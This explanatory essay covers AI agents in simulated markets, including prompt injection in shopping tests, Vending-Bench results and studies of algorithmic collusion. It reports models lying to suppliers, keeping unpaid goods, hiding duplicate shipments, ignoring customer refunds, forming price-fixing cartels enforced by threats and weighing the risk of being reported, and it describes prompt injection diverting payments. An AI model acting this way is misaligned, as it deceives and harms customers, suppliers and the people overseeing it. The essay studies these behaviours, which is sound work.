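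The researchers also tested manipulation by letting some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, invented customer reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Other descriptions contained a prompt injection, which is text that imitates an instruction to the model, in this case to choose that business or avoid its rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already old. The simulated market also had no reviews, refunds or repeat customers, so a business risked nothing by lying in its description.

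### Bargaining measured against theory

Game theory offers a stricter standard for two agents negotiating a contract. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a seller who makes a product for 30 per unit bargains with a buyer who resells it at 60. They take turns, for up to ten rounds, proposing a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely.

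If demand averages 80 and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, an order of 80 units brings in about 4,560 and costs 2,400 to make, which leaves 2,160 to share. If the buyer pays 3,480, each side gains 1,080. A buyer with low demand who signed the same contract would take in about 2,400 and lose 1,080. Buyers with high demand therefore have a reason to pretend that theirs is low, and the seller has to allow for this.

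Liang and Xu compared the agents with a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side makes its best offer given its beliefs and revises those beliefs consistently as it sees the other side's offers. Bargainers who followed it would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The prompts contained every number needed to work out the equilibrium except the buyer's secret, but they did not include a strategy.

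The study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds. The prompt gave each side a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which multiplied its profit with every further round. After discounting, the agents kept only 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu call this a stress test, since a real round takes seconds. The 95.4% figure is more relevant to a firm whose costs don't rise by the second.

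Unprofitable contracts are a more practical concern. Agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money, but the weakest model from each company still signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The figure was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which is easy to add because the calculation takes one line.

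When models bargained with themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In Project Deal, Anthropic's trial with employees' belongings, stronger agents got better terms. Liang and Xu found the same within OpenAI's range, where replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. The pattern did not hold between companies, as Alibaba's strongest model created nearly as much surplus as its rivals but kept only 27% of it when selling to them.

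The discount factors in the prompt affected how agents divided the surplus far more than the choice of model did, accounting for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design can explain. An owner can set that number freely, and it need not match the owner's actual loss from delay. The form of communication also affected the division. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, without accompanying text, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

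### Agents or market?

Agents may need very little skill to do well in a simulated market. Perfect success on Krishnan and Imas's exchange is weak evidence that language models are good traders, because a simple program could have sold its own good and bought another at a fixed price. Their barter results could be more informative, but only if we also calculate how many agents could have succeeded within the available rounds. Knowing the maximum possible score makes a large difference in Chupilkin's bilateral market, where Gemini's 81% seems moderate but is nearly the best achievable.

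Even a consistent bias can depend on how the market presents offers. The leading models in *Magentic Marketplace* chose almost evenly among identical businesses when search results listed them together, but favoured the first proposal when proposals arrived one after another. Holding all proposals for a minute and then showing them together might remove much of the advantage of speed without any change to the models. Bansal and colleagues did not try this, but Chupilkin's call market works on the same principle, and three of his four models did better there than under any other rules he tested.

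Safeguards in the software can also hide weaknesses. Chupilkin's simulator lowered any bid above the buyer's value and raised any asking price below the seller's cost, so no agent could make a loss. Liang and Xu let their agents make losses, and the weaker ones did in almost a fifth of negotiations. A company could not tell from Chupilkin's results alone whether the same models would avoid losses in a market without those limits.

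## Running a simulated business and fixing prices

Liang and Xu's agents negotiated a single contract, but running a shop means bargaining repeatedly, selling the stock that arrives in between, and keeping track of orders and promises for months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that Petersson co-founded, has built a harder successor to Backlund and Petersson's vending test to see how AI agents manage this. In the competitive version, several agents run vending machines side by side, and many of them agreed with competitors to fix prices.

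### One machine for a year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for wholesalers online, bargains with them by email and pays for its orders. The goods arrive in a storage room, and the agent uses tools to move them to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect the cash itself.

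The location costs 2 dollars a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. This threat is mild, because an agent that did nothing could pay for 250 days, whereas Zhang and Shang's agents would have run out of energy in about eight. Most of the pressure to earn comes from the prompt, in which Andon Labs tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. Unsold stock is worth nothing, unlike in *AutoVend*, so a sensible agent lets its stock run down in the last weeks.

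Andon Labs also runs real vending machines and used that experience to make the simulated suppliers more difficult. Some quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, attracting a customer with one offer and then substituting a worse one. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day.

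### What the scores measure

Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of $5,478. By the time Futurism reported on the benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro with just over $8,000. Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 in September. Andon Labs' leaderboard averages five runs per model, though the company ran six for the newest models in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

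The table gives the average final balance in dollars and, where the leaderboard has one, the margin around it. The last column records whether Andon Labs caught the model making false claims to suppliers.

| Model | Final balance | Margin | False claims to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15,515 | ±1,074 | none found |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14,428 | – | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11,182 | ±2,094 | yes |
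| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10,937 | ±1,181 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 10,537 | – | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9,619 | ±1,338 | none found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,235 | – | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8,018 | ±1,367 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 7,524 | ±1,346 | none found |

Many of the gaps are too small to rank the models. Opus 5 took the record from Opus 4.7 by 245 dollars, far less than the margin on either score. The longer trend is clearer. Andon Labs fits a line through the record-holders and finds a rise of 822 dollars a month, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, records can only go up, so a line through them will usually fit well. A company's newer models don't always do better than its older ones. Opus 5.5 earned almost 2,000 dollars less than Opus 5.

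The score also excludes the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs 810 dollars in fees with GPT-6 Astra, 476 with Opus 5.5 and 104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the agents had to pay these fees out of their earnings, as Zhang and Shang's agents do, Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from 1,087 dollars to 381.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars in a year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* concludes from this that even the best models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that amount. But the designers based the estimate on what they think good play could achieve under their rules, not on the results of people who played for a year. The estimate is useful evidence that models can still improve on the test, but weaker evidence of how well human shopkeepers would do, since they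 might also fall for a dishonest supplier or forget an order.

The factors that limit a model's performance have changed since the first version of the test. In that version, Backlund and Petersson found that every model had some runs that derailed. For example, a model might misread a delivery schedule and then get stuck in a loop from which it rarely recovered. They found no clear connection between these failures and when the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) filled up.

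Memory problems may have contributed more to Claude Opus 4.8's poor results. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model did better at "High" reasoning effort than at "Max". At "Max" it generated about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the software condensed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suggests that this made the model forget more. The model rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept separate notes called "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

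### Does dishonesty pay?

Negotiating for a lower price becomes lying when the buyer invents a rival's quote. Models also misstate prices by mistake, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window when it wrote the message, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Opus 5.5 met this standard several times. In one run it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. It had asked its current supplier for that price and been refused, but the new supplier matched it. In another run it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol also invented a quote, which was the first time Andon Labs had seen a GPT model lie to a supplier, and it kept goods that it had never paid for. In its own notes,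 Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Such a lie can win a discount, but the table shows no simple relationship between lying and profit. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-5.5 has the lowest score, and the prices it quoted were also accurate. Claude Fable 5 deceived suppliers, which Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing, but still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting.

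Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in earlier Claude models, but the new model scored much worse. Honesty could explain part of the gap, since Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the prices Opus 4.8 accepted. But honesty does not obviously explain the new model's other mistakes. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than 9,000 dollars in one run for a worthless "membership", and it often left its machine nearly empty.

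Some models treated customers no better than suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 paid 8.54 dollars in refunds over six competitive games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid 655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because it could see no clear penalty. Sol's refunds averaged about 109 dollars a game, which is small compared with final balances in the thousands. In a real shop, ignoring refund requests would be less profitable, because customers who don't get their refunds may not return.

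### Competitors with email

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, and Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. The agents know that their competitors are AI systems, but every agent has a human name, so none can tell which model it is writing to. An agent can also report a competitor to the management. In the July 2026 games, every report received the same automatic reply, and the management never intervened.

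These are good conditions for a cartel, a group of competitors that agree on prices or divide the market. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 recruited its three competitors (Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It then noted to itself that the coordination had worked.

Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors, but it still enforced them. After one agreement, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they undercut the agreed prices. Before accepting one proposal, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors, and then accepted.

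In the five games of Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games are very few, Andon Labs added 24 runs of other business simulations that it uses internally, which are separate from Arena. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12, but with so few runs, the gap is uncertain.

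Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to suggest a deal. After Andon Labs adjusted for this, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's, so email volume explains only part of the difference. In one run, Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

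Some agents sought power over competitors as well as agreements with them. Fable 5 planned to become a rival's wholesale supplier in order to control its prices. According to Inc. Russia, Opus 5 put a similar idea into practice by selling goods wholesale and offering competitors a discount only if they kept their retail prices at the level it wanted. It threatened a price war if they refused. It also proposed dividing the market so that each agent would be the only seller of some products.

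Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. These counts would be more informative with the number of agreements each model made, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Breaking a price agreement deceives a competitor, but customers benefit from the lower price, and competition authorities encourage cartel members to turn on one another. The number of broken agreements therefore measures how far an agent's word can be trusted, while the harm to customers depends on how long the agreements lasted and how much they raised prices.

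News reports have confused the two versions of the benchmark. TechRepublic presents Opus 5's $11,182 as the result of a competition between models, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) does much the same. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure for the single-player test, where Opus 5 had no competitors to collude with, so price-fixing cannot explain the record. Price-fixing did not win Opus 5 the July competition either. Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's report.

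Two months later, Andon Labs ran four games between Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and no cartel formed. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. This is a striking change from Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 also faced different opponents, and an agent needs a willing partner to fix prices. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

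### When it pays to keep an agreement

One of the July games shows how easily these agreements can break down. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 to buy. The others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 lowered its price to $2.14 as well. Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

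Economists explain such behaviour by comparing what a seller gains from cheating today with what it loses afterwards. Suppose the three machines together sell 90 bottles a day and customers always choose the cheapest, as Andon Labs says Arena's customers almost always do. If all three agents keep to 2.15 dollars, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and earns 19.50 dollars a day. An agent that charges 2.14 dollars sells all 90, if its machine holds that many, and earns 57.60 dollars. Cheating therefore earns it an extra 38.10 dollars on the first day.

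What happens next depends on the competitors. The textbook case assumes that they respond the following day by cutting their prices to cost and never trust the cheat again, so that nobody makes a profit from then on. Let m be the profit per bottle, Q the number of bottles sold per day and δ (delta) the weight that the agent gives to a dollar tomorrow compared with a dollar today. An agent that keeps the agreement forever earns mQ/3 every day, which is worth (mQ/3)(1 + δ + δ² + …) in today's money. The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − δ). An agent that cheats earns almost mQ once and then nothing. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if:

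(mQ/3) / (1 − δ) ≥ mQ, which means δ ≥ 2/3

The profit per bottle and the number of bottles cancel out, so in this simple case the height of the agreed price doesn't matter. With n sellers the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so the threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 3/4 for the four agents in Opus 4.6's cartel. Larger cartels are harder to hold together because each member gives up more sales by keeping to the agreed price.

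Only the final balance counts in Arena, so a dollar earned on day 300 is worth as much as one earned on day 3, and an agent has little reason to value tomorrow's dollar at less than two thirds of today's. By this calculation, GPT-5.6 Sol should have kept its own agreement. It gained $38.10 by breaking it, but if the others had punished it with a permanent price war, it would have lost $19.50 a day, and its losses would have exceeded the gain within two days.

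But Opus 5 only matched the new price. If Kimi K3 did the same, each agent would again sell 30 bottles, now at a profit of 64 cents instead of 65, and would earn 19.20 dollars a day. Cheating would then cost Sol 30 cents a day, so it would take 127 days to lose what it had gained in one. Such a mild response makes cheating very attractive, at least until another agent cuts its price to 2.13 dollars. The price war that Opus 4.8 threatened is much closer to what a stable cartel needs in theory. Opus 5's conditional wholesale discount would also help keep a cartel stable, because a competitor that cheated would lose the discount as well as its share of the profits.

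The known end date undermines the agreement further. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so every agent should undercut the others then. An agent that expects this has no reason to keep to the agreement on the second-to-last day, so it should undercut then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so the agreement should collapse at the start. But people in laboratory experiments usually cooperate until shortly before the end. Arena's agents kept some agreements going, so they don't seem to follow the reasoning to its conclusion either.

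The agents' exact goal matters as much. Andon Labs scores each agent individually, but TechRepublic describes the mission as making more money than the other models. An agent that wants to finish first gains nothing from a cartel whose members all earn the same, and one day of undercutting puts it $57.60 ahead of both rivals. A model that treats Arena as a contest will therefore break more agreements than one that treats it as a business, even if both are equally honest.

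### Collusion in controlled experiments

In Arena, the agents differ in their suppliers, stock and prices, and in how much they write to one another, so it is hard to say what caused a cartel or how much it cost customers. Economists have studied the same problem in much simpler markets, where they can calculate the competitive price and the price a monopolist would choose.

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known of these experiments. They used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error that involves no language. Each of two sellers keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the prices that both charged last time. After each period, the seller updates the entry it used:

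Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + δ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the seller just made, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the value of the best price available there. The learning rate α determines how far one experience changes the entry. The programs could not communicate, and they were not programmed to cooperate.

The economists measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%), and found that profits typically settled between 70% and 90%. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and over the next few periods both returned to the higher level. The programs had learned to punish cheating enough to make it unprofitable, and then to return to cooperation. But they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this, and a company could not leave its prices to chance for that long.

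Language models removed that obstacle because they are already trained when they enter the market. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of market. Each agent saw past prices and profits, kept notes, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Within a few hundred periods, pairs of agents charged well above the competitive price.

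The researchers then compared two sets of instructions, neither of which would look suspicious to a company's lawyer. One included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were lower with that set, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also analysed the agents' written plans and found that worries about starting a price war helped keep prices high.

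Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. In 2024 Ryan Lin, Siddhartha Ojha, Kevin Cai and Maxwell Chen tested language-model agents in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. When several products were on sale, the agents tended to specialise in different ones without being instructed to.

Firms can earn more by each specialising in one product. In a simple example, two firms can both make two products, and each product sells for 6 dollars above cost, minus 1 dollar for every unit on the market. If the firms compete, each makes 2 units of each product, the price is 2 dollars above cost, and each firm earns 8 dollars in total. If each firm instead takes one product for itself and makes 3 units, the price is 3 dollars above cost and each firm earns 9 dollars. Customers get a quarter less of each product and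 pay a higher price. Specialisation can also be harmless, for instance when each firm is better at making one of the products, so researchers need to know the firms' costs before they call it collusion.

In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues let sellers in a double auction send one another messages, and found that communication made collusion more likely and that its extent also depended on the model. In 2026 Jussi Keppo and colleagues found that collusion between language-model sellers weakened when there were more sellers, which agrees with the calculation above. It also weakened when the sellers differed in patience or in the data they could see. This suggests that collusion is a greater worry in markets where most sellers buy the same pricing agent from one supplier than in those where many companies use different agents.

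Arena adds explicit agreement to these findings. Calvano's programs and the GPT-4 agents had no way to make a promise, and the law in most countries is hard to apply to high prices that nobody agreed on. Arena's agents wrote emails naming a price and asking for consent. These emails would be ordinary evidence of a crime if human managers had sent them. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar agreements anyway. Companies whose agents negotiate by email would at least leave a record that an investigator could read.

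### Following instructions in a game

Critics object that the agents did what Andon Labs set them up to do. It told them that only money would count and gave them competitors they could write to, and in the July games the management answered every complaint with a form letter. Under such rules, an agent that fixes prices may just be playing the game well. Some critics add that business people often exaggerate rival offers, and that whoever deploys an agent should decide how ruthless it may be.

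Inc. Russia reports that the Andon Labs researchers acknowledge the models knew they were in a simulation, and that they regard the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for comparing how reliable different models are. Petersson still thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the results. He argues that a person normally knows the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models can reliably tell the two apart. If agents eventually run much of the economy, people will have to decide whether to trust systems that lied and broke promises when profit was the goal.

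Petersson's argument shifts the burden of proof, which is reasonable for a company about to give an agent access to its bank account. It is less convincing as a prediction, because some of the models cited the simulation to justify their behaviour. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were only "part of the simulation". An agent that reasons like this might behave better with real customers, or it might mistake them for simulated ones.

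The differences between models answer the critics better. GPT-5.5 rejected every price agreement other agents offered it, in the same games where Fable 5 kept proposing them, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude in the same kind of game where Opus 5 had formed many cartels. If the goal of making money were enough to produce collusion, all four models would have colluded. The goal and the lack of enforcement created an opportunity to collude, but whether an agent took it depended heavily on the model.

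The reasons for refusing also varied. Andon Labs reports that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, the reason seemed to be concern about the consequences, and in one case it turned down a price agreement as risky and "probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had explained its refusals by saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. A model that refuses because of the consequences may behave well only where it expects to be watched. However, these explanations come from text the models generated, which may not describe what determined their choices.

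Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. The company suggests that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what does the most harm, but calls this idea speculative. Another possible explanation is that the model's training contained many clear examples of insurance fraud as a crime and far fewer of shopkeepers agreeing on prices. One refused offence is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

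Andon Labs could test the critics' objection by adding a sentence to the prompt that forbids price agreements with competitors. If the cartels disappeared, the main cause would be incomplete instructions, which a business can correct. TechRepublic cites an encouraging result from another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour of every model. But Fish and her colleagues' results suggest that forbidding agreements might not be enough to keep prices competitive, because their agents were not told to collude and had no way to make agreements, yet still charged more than a competitive market would allow.

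## How companies form, and whether AI agents form them

The agents that formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena each kept their own machine, stock and bank balance. People who form a company go further: they pool their resources and accept direction from someone. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why they do this. If markets coordinate production well, typists and welders could sell each hour of work to whoever needed it, and nobody would need an employer.

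Coase answered that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find sellers, agree on a price and write a contract, and an employer who can tell staff what to do avoids much of this. But managing people is costly too, and it gets harder as a firm grows. QuantEcon's *Coase's Theory of the Firm* quotes the resulting rule that a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market.

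AI agents could affect both sides of this comparison. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) that agents will make outside deals cheaper, which would favor smaller firms under Coase's rule. But agents could also favor larger firms by making staff cheaper to supervise, so the rule alone doesn't predict whether firms will shrink or grow.

### Axtell's model

Coase compared costs but did not describe how individuals come together. Axtell (1999), in *The Emergence of Firms in a Population of Agents*, simulated that process with workers who follow a few fixed rules. Each worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. If the efforts in a firm add up to E, the firm produces:

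O = aE + bE²

The squared term makes cooperation worthwhile. With a = b = 1, two people who each supply an effort of 0.5 produce 0.75 apiece on their own, or 1.5 in total, but 2 together. The firm divides its output equally among its N members, and each member weighs income against leisure:

U = (O/N)^θ · (1 − e)^(1−θ)

Here U is the worker's satisfaction and θ (theta) is how much the worker cares about income, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exclusively). Workers regularly reconsider how hard to work, and they move to another firm they know about or start a new one whenever that would leave them better off.

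The table applies these formulas to firms whose members all have θ = 0.8. It gives the effort at which no member gains by working more or less, given what the others do.

| Members | Effort of each | Income of each | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.58 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 2.12 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 2.26 | 1.69 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A firm grows at first because each newcomer makes everyone else's effort more productive. But a member of a firm of 20 receives only a twentieth of any extra output and gives up all of the leisure needed to produce it, so members put in less effort as the firm grows. The two effects balance at eight members, and a member of a firm of 50 would be better off working alone.

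Real workers differ in how much they want income, and these differences speed up the decline. With the same a and b, a worker with θ = 0.5 stops working once the others' combined effort passes 1.62, which two hard-working colleagues can supply. Such free riders still collect an equal share. The members who care most about income do most of the work, so they gain most from leaving for a smaller firm. Their departure cuts output sharply, which gives the next most productive members a reason to leave.

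Effort also fluctuates in large firms, because when it drops, many members respond at once by working harder and together they overshoot. Axtell found that among workers with θ = 0.7, this makes the equilibrium unstable in any firm with more than six members. Firms in the simulation therefore keep forming, growing and collapsing, although the distribution of firm sizes hardly changes.

That distribution resembles American data, with many small firms and a few huge ones. Growth rates also match, which is why *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) still uses the model as a test case. The match is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks because, as Axtell acknowledges, earlier economists had produced similarly skewed sizes just by letting firms grow at random. His results also barely changed when he altered the workers' preferences, pay or contacts, so we can't use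 the size distribution to determine which version is right.

### What would count as a company

Four features separate a company from a crowd of traders. Its members pool resources, such as money, stock or effort. They divide labour in a way that lasts beyond a single task. They have a rule for sharing income, and someone has authority to direct the others. Legal registration is a separate step. For each feature, it matters whether the agents created it or the designers supplied it.

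This standard is hard to meet. Axtell's workers pool their effort freely, but he wrote the equal-shares rule himself, and in the basic version nobody has a boss or a specialised job. His model explains why people would gather into groups of changing size, but not the form of those groups, which he built in.

In many demonstrations with language models, the researchers create the firms in advance. In CompeteAI, from 2023, Qinlin Zhao and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in charge of two restaurants that compete for customers in a virtual town. Both restaurants exist from the start, and each is managed by a single agent, so there are no members who could pool anything or take orders. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) reports that simulations of this type have reproduced price convergence and winner-takes-all outcomes. These findings concern competition between firms and would be the same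 whoever had founded the firms.

Role-play software companies such as ChatDev give agents job titles, including chief executive, programmer and tester. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes ChatDev's organisation chart as a scaffold borrowed from real firms to help agents complete a bounded task. The designers set the division of labour and the authority, both of which end with the task, and there is no income to share. A person can also found a company and leave agents to run it. The journalist Evan Ratliff did this in 2025, and Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that the results "regularly went off the rails".

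Agents sometimes divide work without instructions. Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm of agents searching software for security flaws with independent agents that each had a pre-assigned area. The swarm's members built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of flaw. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common, and for the core parts of the software they used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so specialisation changed which flaws the agents found more than how many tokens they used to find each one. Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes Economy of Minds, a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, earn or lose it according to their contribution, and gradually develop specialised roles. This division of labour lasts, but it comes from a market rather than from agents employing one another.

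Authority has also emerged in a simulation. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents start in anarchy and compete for resources, as in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that they then formed social contracts and handed enforcement to an authority, and presents this as evidence that agents can create institutions spontaneously. The institution resembles a state more than a company, because it keeps the peace between separate producers rather than organising production.

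### When the firm is supplied but doesn't hold together

Agents can also fail at running a company someone else designed. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Rohit Krishnan set up a simulated service company with five agents, one each for operations, finance, customers, engineering and compliance. A customer had an outage long enough to entitle it to a review and a credit. The finance agent's summary left out the decision that had caused the delay, the engineering agent shortened the account further, and the operations agent updated the official record to match. All five agents received conclusive evidence in the fifth round, but none of them corrected the record, which still showed the customer's compensation clock as stopped.

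A single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not make this mistake, which suggests that dividing the work caused it. Coase would have recognised the loss of information as a cost of management. But Krishnan does not say how many runs he did or which model he used, and he found the effect only after several other designs had failed to produce it, including some in which all the agents could see the same document. The result therefore shows that such a failure can happen, but not how common it is. A company with AI staff can take the simple precaution of letting all its agents see the same documents.

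Vertical Screen (2026) reports that Krishnan also compared three ways of organising work on 15 tasks: a strong model working alone, a hub that split each task among three workers and revised their answers, and a market in which three models bid for each task.

| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Hub with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |
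| Market with bids | 7.2 | $1.34 |

By Coase's rule, nobody would set up the hub, since it cost four times as much as the market and produced worse work. However, the hub divided each task into parts while the market assigned it whole, so the difference may come more from splitting small tasks than from hierarchy. In *Homo Agenticus*, Krishnan concludes that a hub helps only when work can be divided into separate parts. The comparison used fifteen short tasks, so it gives little idea of what would happen in a job too large for one agent.

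### Thirty agents choosing leaders

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) comes closer to letting agents build organisations for themselves. Thirty agents decide whether to lead a group (as a "centre"), join one (as a "delegate") or stay alone.

Every group pays a fixed fee of 1 per round, whatever its size, and splits it equally. Sharing the fee is the only economy of scale. A delegate also loses 0.6 per round for giving up control. The centre can exploit any of its delegates by taking 0.4 per round from each of them until the end of the epoch, a period of five rounds in which nobody can leave. The software then removes every exploited delegate from the group. In a group of m members, of whom k are exploited, the payoffs per round are:

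- centre: −1/m + 0.4k
- delegate: −1/m − 0.6, and a further −0.4 if exploited
- agent on its own: −1

Joining an honest centre is worthwhile if 1/m + 0.6 is at most 1, where m is the number of members, so the group needs at least three. An exploited delegate is worse off than an agent working alone, whatever the size of the group.

Groups also have an upper limit, beyond which the threat of departure no longer keeps a centre honest. After each round the game continues with a probability of 99%. Exploiting one delegate for an epoch is therefore worth about 1.96 to the centre, slightly less than five times 0.4. Losing that delegate raises the centre's own fee from 1/m to 1/(m − 1) in every later round. In a group of seven, this costs the centre an expected 2.26 over the rest of the game, so exploitation doesn't pay. In a group of eight it costs only 1.70, and exploitation does pay. The general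 condition for an honest centre is:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

Here κ is the fee, d the amount taken per round, L the number of rounds in an epoch, δ the probability of continuing, and α the probability that an exploited delegate notices and leaves. In the simulations, α is 1 and the right-hand side is about 48.5. Larger groups offer members a lower fee but give the centre less reason to care about losing any one of them. Putting all 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires five to ten centres, an arrangement the researchers call polycentric.

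The study included ten simulations of 20 epochs each, in five matched pairs. Every agent ran on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two OpenAI models. In each pair, one simulation began with all 30 agents under a single centre and the other with all of them free. All ten became polycentric at some point, meaning that at least two groups of three to seven members existed at once. This was true in 117 of the 200 epochs, 55 after a centralised start and 62 after a decentralised one. But agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of that size. Some groups grew to 14 members and then broke up.

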